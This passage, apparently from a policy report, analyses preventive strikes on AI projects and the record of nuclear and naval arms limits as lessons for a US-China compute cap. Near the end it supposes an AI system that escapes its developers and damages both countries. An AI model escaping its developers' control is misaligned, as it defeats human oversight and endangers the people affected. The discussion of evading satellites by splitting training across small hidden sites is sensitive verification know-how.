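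Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so he sees no single moment that would justify a war. He wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI, while dispersing and protecting their own systems. In April 2026, David Frelinger and Mazarr's former co-author Karl Mueller proposed a related plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, and would make the AI industry resilient enough to ride out a conflict. Both plans would reduce the temptation to strike first, but they would also make it harder to stop a project that broke an agreed limit.

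### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons capability before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret programme to build a bomb. The programme relied on enriching uranium, which was easier to hide than a reactor. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that its staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed parts of his story, but inspectors found a large enrichment programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

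Iraq never got a bomb, as defenders of the raid point out, but the war and the inspections that followed, not the raid, ended its secret programme. No one can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor.

Israel's attack on a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007 is a better case for force. Syria was building a single reactor with North Korean help, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating.

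Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke, while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Abecassis puts the damage at 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the destroyed centrifuges within months and went on enriching uranium. A 290-day AI training run would take 326 days if the cluster lost 11 percent of its chips at the start.

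The attacks of June 2025 did far more damage. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and on 22 June American aircraft dropped bunker-busting bombs on the underground plant at Fordow and on Natanz. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, but the Pentagon's spokesman later estimated one to two years. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further strikes on nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

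The bombing also left inspectors knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026, Reuters reports, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency also could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and that its last estimate dates from the day the attacks began.

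In the latest quarter, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and an American reward offer for information about its nuclear programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA's board meeting on 19 November. Iran had begun restricting inspectors years before the strikes, so the strikes do not explain all of the lost access. But the bombing set back Iran's enrichment industry and left outsiders much less certain about what remained.

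For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compiled cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the target before, when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they examined whether such attacks delay proliferation and found a mixed record, with limited success.

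There have been too few such attacks to estimate reliably how often they succeed. Attackers also choose the programmes they fear most, so a programme that recovered after a raid might have advanced even faster without one.

### Preventive attack in international law

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to deal with a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

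Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent. They often cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in a dispute with Britain in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Few governments accept a right to preventive attack, which aims at a danger that may arise later. A UN panel of senior statesmen and officials concluded in 2004 that a state facing a threat that was not imminent should take its evidence to the Security Council, because letting one state act alone would let all states do so.

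After the Osirak raid, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel for violating the Charter. In June 2025 the United States told the Council that its strikes on Iran were collective self-defence on behalf of Israel. The Council, where the United States has a veto, did not condemn them. The lack of condemnation is better evidence of the protection a veto gives than of a change in the law.

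Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defence because they regard a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as aggressive. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Under present law, however, training a model is not an armed attack, even if the model could later help carry one out. Threatening sabotage may also be illegal, since the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be.

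The law is less clear on the lower steps of the ladder. No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage, but many lawyers consider a cyberattack that destroys equipment, as Stuxnet did, a use of force. An AI treaty could not by itself permit its members to bomb outsiders, because Article 103 gives the UN Charter priority over other agreements. The emergency clause in Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore need the backing of a Security Council resolution to be lawful against an unwilling state.

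### Force against a weak state

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that countries in a moratorium on frontier AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a strike is at least militarily possible against a weak country outside an agreement. The unlicensed site in the earlier example, with 200,000 H100-equivalents, is a single large building or campus, and the host could probably do little to retaliate.

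Iraq's experience suggests that a developer that had lost one large site would have reason to use several small ones. Satellites struggle to find sites with fewer than roughly 10,000 chips. Eight hidden sites with 10,000 chips each could together perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year if they could work as one cluster. The half-trained model might also survive on a few drives in another country.

Force would therefore work best when the target could not rebuild. Syria depended on foreign help for its reactor, and most countries depend on foreign chips. If the United States and China had already stopped deliveries, destroying 200,000 chips could end a project that would otherwise have resumed within months. But if the members could wait, the chip shortage alone might persuade the host to give in.

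Even a successful strike could kill technicians and cut off hospitals or banks that rented computers in the same building. The members could lower these risks by warning the staff to leave or by sabotaging the power supply first, though backup power might keep the run going for a while. They would also have to be sure of their evidence. A single alarm that indicates a 30 percent chance of cheating is a poor reason to bomb a country, though it might justify sending inspectors.

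### Force between the United States and China

An attack on a nuclear power could do far more harm than it prevented. Suppose that leaders value falling under a rival's dominance at −100 and nuclear war at −1,000. If there is an even chance that the rival is about to achieve dominance, and an even chance that an attack would stop it, the attack avoids an expected loss of 25. It is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the risk of nuclear war by less than 2.5 percentage points. Even with perfect intelligence and an attack certain to succeed, the limit would be 10 points.

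Leaders who thought domination was as bad as nuclear war would accept much greater risks to prevent it, so the argument over MAIM depends heavily on how decisive superintelligence would be. Espionage and deniable sabotage carry less risk than missiles, so Washington and Beijing are most likely to use them. They would also undermine a verification scheme, because each government would suspect the other of using inspectors and monitoring equipment to prepare the next attack. An agreement should at least protect declared data centres from sabotage while inspections continue.

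The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme when China had no bomb and the United States had overwhelming military superiority. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev about stopping the programme, possibly by force, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the following month.

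## What happened to earlier limits when relations worsened

Attacks have seldom ended an arms limit. More often a government gave lawful notice and left, stopped sharing information, or stayed in the treaty and broke it in secret.

### The naval treaties

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), built or under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. Japan had reason to consider the proposal, because an arms race would have burdened its economy and the head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a mutual limit would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

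In February 1922, five powers signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of their capital ships and aircraft carriers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships of the largest permitted size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 |
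| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 9 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 5 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 5 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to strengthen their bases across much of the Pacific, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer in its own waters. The caps were below existing levels, so most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships, according to a U.S. Navy history.

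The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments had to tell each other when they started building a new capital ship or carrier and how large it would be, and they checked these reports through naval attachés, spies and newspapers.

Other warships could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and the treaty did not limit their number. All three leading navies began building cruisers close to that size. By 1930 Britain had built or ordered 15 cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan 12, while the US Congress had authorised 23. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to cap them. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific.

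The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It divided cruisers into heavy and light, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains, and allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. The British and Japanese figures matched what those navies already had or had ordered. The treaty also postponed the building of replacement battleships until the end of 1936, except for some that France and Italy were already allowed to build, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

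Navies then exploited the next gap in the limits. Japan designed its Mogami class as light cruisers, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in turrets that the navy later replaced with 8-inch ones. The United States and Britain responded with large light cruisers of their own. Japan had also begun a small aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, because the 1922 treaty did not count carriers under 10,000 tons. The London treaty closed that loophole before the ship was finished.

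Some ships were heavier than their governments declared. Japan announced the Mogami class at 8,500 tons, but the ships weighed about 11,000 tons after repairs to their weak hulls. Several Japanese and Italian heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a tenth or more. A foreign attaché could estimate a ship's length from the shore but not its weight. Some of the excess came from poor design calculations rather than deceit. The excess had little effect on the naval balance. If all 12 Japanese heavy cruisers had been a tenth too heavy, Japan would have gained the tonnage of about one extra cruiser.

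Politics in Japan did more damage to the treaties. Many naval officers resented Japan's lower ratio, and in November 1930 an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the London treaty through. Hamaguchi died the following year. Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. Officers who opposed the treaties then forced out many of the admirals who supported them. In talks in 1934, Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain, but they refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and both treaties' caps on fleet size ended on 31 December 1936.

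The other powers tried to save part of the system. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that kept the exchange of building plans and the limits on individual ships, but did not cap total tonnage (the preamble appears in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937 and hid the work behind screens. When Japan would not disclose its plans, the three governments raised their own battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

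The treaties delayed the battleship race and redirected part of it. The United States, Britain and Japan laid down no battleships from 1923 to the end of 1936. In 1922 the United States gave up 13 capital ships it was already building, which would have totaled about 550,000 tons. It finished two of them as aircraft carriers, and its allowance of 18 heavy cruisers added about 180,000 tons. So by 1930 carriers and cruisers had replaced less than half of the abandoned tonnage, and the navy would have wanted some of those cruisers anyway. Congress might also have cancelled some of the battleships to save money, so the whole reduction cannot be attributed to the treaty.

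Tonnage understates how much the redirection mattered, because carriers proved more important than battleships in the Pacific war. The treaties also gave Japan's rivals two years of warning, which was useful because a battleship took three or four years to build, although Washington and London were slow to act on it. A similar notice period for an AI limit would have to account for how fast a developer could train a forbidden model. In the earlier example, a cluster of a million chips needed only 29 days.

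### The test moratorium of 1958–61

From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They had made separate declarations instead of signing an agreement, and none had promised to give notice before resuming. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume but would announce any tests in advance. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

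Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and again in 1961 over the status of West Berlin. In July 1961 Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume. The Berlin Wall went up in August. The Soviet government announced the decision to resume testing on 30 August and carried out the first test two days later. Soviet scientists conducted more than 50 tests in a little over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

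The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere near its Pacific sites until April 1962, partly because its laboratories were poorly prepared. The Soviet Union had used the last weeks of the moratorium to prepare. Better instruments would not have saved the moratorium, because everyone could already detect tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev wanted new weapons and a show of strength during a crisis, and he expected to gain more from them than from another year of restraint.

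### A treaty that outlived the limit

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it built Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly developed weapons while openly making medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme at its peak. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

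In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Washington asked for an explanation in March 1980, three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and poor relations made it easier to dismiss the American charge as propaganda. Firmer evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992.

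The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention began during a thaw, so bad relations did not cause it, but they made it harder to resolve. After Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain stayed in the convention and pressed Moscow privately. In 1992 Russia agreed to allow visits, but the process stalled within a few years and Russia's main military biological sites stayed closed. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on an inspection protocol for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to detect cheating and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

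More than 180 states now belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would count as a success if treaties were judged only by whether they are still in force, even though the Soviet Union, one of its founding parties, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while bound by it.

### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and sent each other more than 10,000 notifications over the treaty's life, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

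Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. In August 2022, six months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them restart, and in November it called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023. On 21 February, Putin suspended Russian participation. The treaty allowed withdrawal but had no provision for suspension.

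According to the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, Russia was using the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine but kept honouring its numerical limits. In March 2023 a senior diplomat announced that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). A day later Moscow clarified that it would still announce launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

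In June 2023 the Biden administration responded by withholding its own notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, which it called countermeasures. The same week it offered arms control talks without conditions, according to *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty* (Madhani, 2023). Russia did not accept the offer while the war continued.

Without data, no one could rule out small breaches. In its last report, from September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes an American assessment that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024 but may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Satellites supported the finding that there was no large breach, but they could not count individual warheads inside missiles.

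In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, argues that Russia had flouted the treaty for years and that the United States would have been binding itself alone. This argument fits the missing inspections well, but it fits the warhead limit less well because the United States had found no large breach.

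Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said on 11 February that Russia would keep respecting the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. The US Air Force is ready to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and restore nuclear weapons to all its B-52 bombers if ordered, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, complained about these preparations but acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, according to Мамров's (2026) report for Russian state television, *Гатилов*.

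Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1,770 for the United States. These totals don't prove that either country has passed the old limit, because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. Kristensen and colleagues also estimate that Russia could raise its deployed total by up to 60 percent. Loading the warheads would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines, and several years for land-based missiles. In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists expects each side to assume the worst about the other's plans now that no agreement exists.

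The three-way summit in Shenzhen did not change this. According to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said a day later that there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, or with China as well, though he thought the summit might help bring them closer.

### Limits that lasted

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies negotiated an agreement on incidents at sea and signed it in May 1972.

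The agreement forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at them. Ships may not shine searchlights at each other's bridges, and a ship that shadows another has to stay out of its way. Naval officers meet every year to review incidents, largely out of public view. The agreement doesn't limit how many ships either side may have or where they may sail on the high seas.

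The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s, and it was still in force after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, more than 100 American and Soviet ships gathered in the Mediterranean without a serious collision. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less common than in the 1960s. The agreement did not prevent all incidents, however, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

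| Limit | What each side gave up | Possible gain from a breach | Would others notice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Battleships it wanted | Large | Usually, but not exact weights | Lasted until Japan's notice ran out |
| Test moratorium | New warhead designs | Large in a crisis | Yes, for tests in the atmosphere | Collapsed after almost three years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A weapon Washington had already renounced | Large in Soviet eyes | Seldom | Treaty survives; Moscow broke it for about two decades |
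| New START | Additional warheads and its secrecy about them | Moderate | Only with inspections and data | Checks failed before the limits expired |
| Partial test ban of 1963 | Tests outside underground sites | Small | Usually | Still in force |
| Incidents at sea | Dangerous manoeuvres | Small | Yes, the other crew sees them | Still in force |
| Missile launch notices of 1988 | Surprise in tests | Small | Yes | Russia kept it in 2023 |

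The limits that survived generally let armed forces keep the weapons they valued most. Each party also benefited directly from complying, since a captain who avoids a collision saves his own ship. The repeated game described earlier shows why this helps in a crisis. If undetected cheating is worth 3.2 instead of 5, and leaders' horizons shorten so that δ falls to 0.6, a detection rate of about 7 percent is still enough to deter it, compared with 67 percent for the ordinary limit. Breaches of the rules at sea are also far easier to detect than deterrence requires.

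A limit that is easy to keep can still become a bargaining chip. China and the United States have held similar naval safety talks since 1998. China cancelled them in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in April 2024. The talks were useful to both navies, but cancelling them let Beijing show its anger with little sacrifice and no military risk.

### How often states leave, and who signs

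Formal exits from treaties are uncommon. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,400 multilateral agreements signed since 1945. His count leaves out states that stay in a treaty and break it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention, and agreements that expire, like New START, so it does not show that the other agreements worked.

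Many agreements include an end date. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection and found that states are more likely to choose a limited term when they are unsure how circumstances will change. A limited term lets them renegotiate, as the naval powers did in 1930, without anyone breaking a promise. But the end date can arrive when relations are too poor to agree on anything new, as it did in February 2026.

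Changes inside and between countries also predict when agreements end early. In *Terminating Alliances* (2007), Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun examined alliances between pairs of states formed from 1816 to 1989. States were more likely to break an alliance after a shift in their power, a change in their political system or a new alliance with another state. Japan's domestic changes between 1930 and 1934 fit this pattern. But allies want to help each other, so the results may apply only partly to rivals that limit their weapons.

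Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) covers 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997. Peace lasted longer when the agreement included measures such as demilitarised zones and joint commissions to settle disputes. Fortna controlled for how hard peace was to keep, including how decisively the war had ended. The finding supports arrangements like the naval officers' yearly meeting, although a ceasefire gives both sides a more immediate benefit than an arms limit does.

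All such comparisons must account for selection, because states may agree only to what they already meant to do. Suppose that 70 of 100 states would keep a limit without any treaty. All 70 sign, along with ten others, and the treaty leads five of those ten to comply. So 75 of the 80 signatories comply, or 94 percent, while none of the 20 states outside the treaty do. The treaty looks extremely effective, but it has changed the behaviour of only five states.

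Political scientists have debated whether treaty commitments change what governments do, using data on a promise under International Monetary Fund rules not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that made the promise usually kept it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein used a model that allowed for unobserved reasons to sign and found that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by comparing similar countries that had and had not made the promise, and still found an effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu concluded in 2016 that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made members less likely to seek a bomb, even after accounting for which states joined.

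New START is a clear case in which one side agreed to limits it already mostly met. In the first data exchange, in 2011, Russia had 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed launchers, below the treaty's limits on each, while the United States had 1,800 on 882, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Russia had to cut only its total number of launchers, from 865 to 800. By September 2022 Russia had 1,549 warheads, 12 more than in 2011, and the United States had 1,420. The treaty may still have restrained Russia, because both governments planned new missiles and submarines on the assumption that the limits would hold. But Russia's eleven years of compliance are weak evidence that it would accept a deep cut.

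The Washington Naval Treaty is better evidence than New START that a limit can change what states do, because the United States abandoned ships it was already building. A strict compute cap would resemble the Washington treaty more closely, because it would also require states to give up things they would otherwise build or do.

### Which pressures exist between Washington and Beijing

Governments already practice linkage, using one agreement to win an unrelated dispute. American and Chinese officials held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, but China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In February 2026 Beijing reportedly warned Washington that a possible $20 billion arms sale to Taiwan could derail Trump's visit to China, according to Liang.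 Both governments could also link AI to their tariff dispute, because the tariff truce runs out in January.

Ambiguous evidence is also a problem. The United States alleges that China has resumed nuclear testing. Officials from the two countries have met quietly this year to discuss the charge. That is a better response than the long public quarrel over Sverdlovsk, but the two countries have no agreed way to settle the charge. An allegation about a secret training run would be at least as hard to resolve.

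Domestic opposition is easier to see in Washington than in Beijing. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November's elections, and Charles Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment", Reuters reported. Schumer objected to Trump's closeness to rival leaders. Other Democrats have introduced resolutions urging nuclear risk talks with China, so politicians who oppose the summit may still support limits. The Chinese leadership can suppress public criticism, which also hides from outsiders whether the army objects.

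New technology that the treaty does not cover would weaken an AI limit faster than it weakened the naval treaties. Designers needed years to produce a cruiser that exploited the 10,000-ton rule, while better training methods can raise the effective size of a capped training run severalfold in a year. Leaving out a state can also weaken a limit. Washington let New START lapse partly because it did not cover China, and either party to an AI cap might make the same complaint about a third country.

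Shortened time horizons are the least visible of these pressures. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in December. Neither was openly preparing for war with the other. A confrontation over Taiwan could change that within days, as the confrontation over Berlin did in 1961.

The gap between American and Chinese nuclear forces shows how far apart the two countries' terms can be even when their leaders get on. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump told Fox News that China would stop building nuclear weapons if the United States cut 2,000 of its own. That would be more than half of the American stockpile of about 3,700. In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026), an analyst says China avoided committing in Shenzhen to three-way nuclear negotiations that it considers unfair.

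An essay on the website China Focus is more hopeful about AI. It starts from Biden and Xi's agreement in Lima in November 2024 that a human should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It argues that rules for AI are possible now because perhaps two dozen organisations in the United States and China do most frontier work, and that the chance will pass as the industry spreads. Having few parties does make a limit easier to negotiate and monitor, but New START was not durable even though it had only two.

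### Can a crisis produce an agreement?

Dangerous incidents have sometimes led rivals to cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed the partial test ban. Naval collisions in the 1960s similarly led to the agreement on incidents at sea. If AI follows this pattern, a frightening accident could do more to bring about a cap than years of good relations.

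The Berlin and Cuban crises came little more than a year apart and had opposite effects on nuclear testing. One plausible reason is that Khrushchev thought new tests would help him in the contest over Berlin, whereas after the Cuban crisis he and Kennedy both feared a war that neither could control. An AI system that escaped its developers and damaged both countries might push them toward limits, as the Cuban crisis did. A system that gave one army an advantage in a confrontation over Taiwan would be more like the bombs tested in 1961, because each side would want it more as the danger grew. These are only a few cases, and a list of crises that ended in treaties leaves out those that ended in war.

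Fear also tends to produce agreements that are quick to write. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report on 11 November that the three powers were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. The declaration they issued eight days later had no steps for managing nuclear risks. In 1963 negotiators finished the partial test ban in 12 days, but their governments had been working on the subject for five years. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft ban that excluded underground tests in August 1962, two months before the Cuban crisis.
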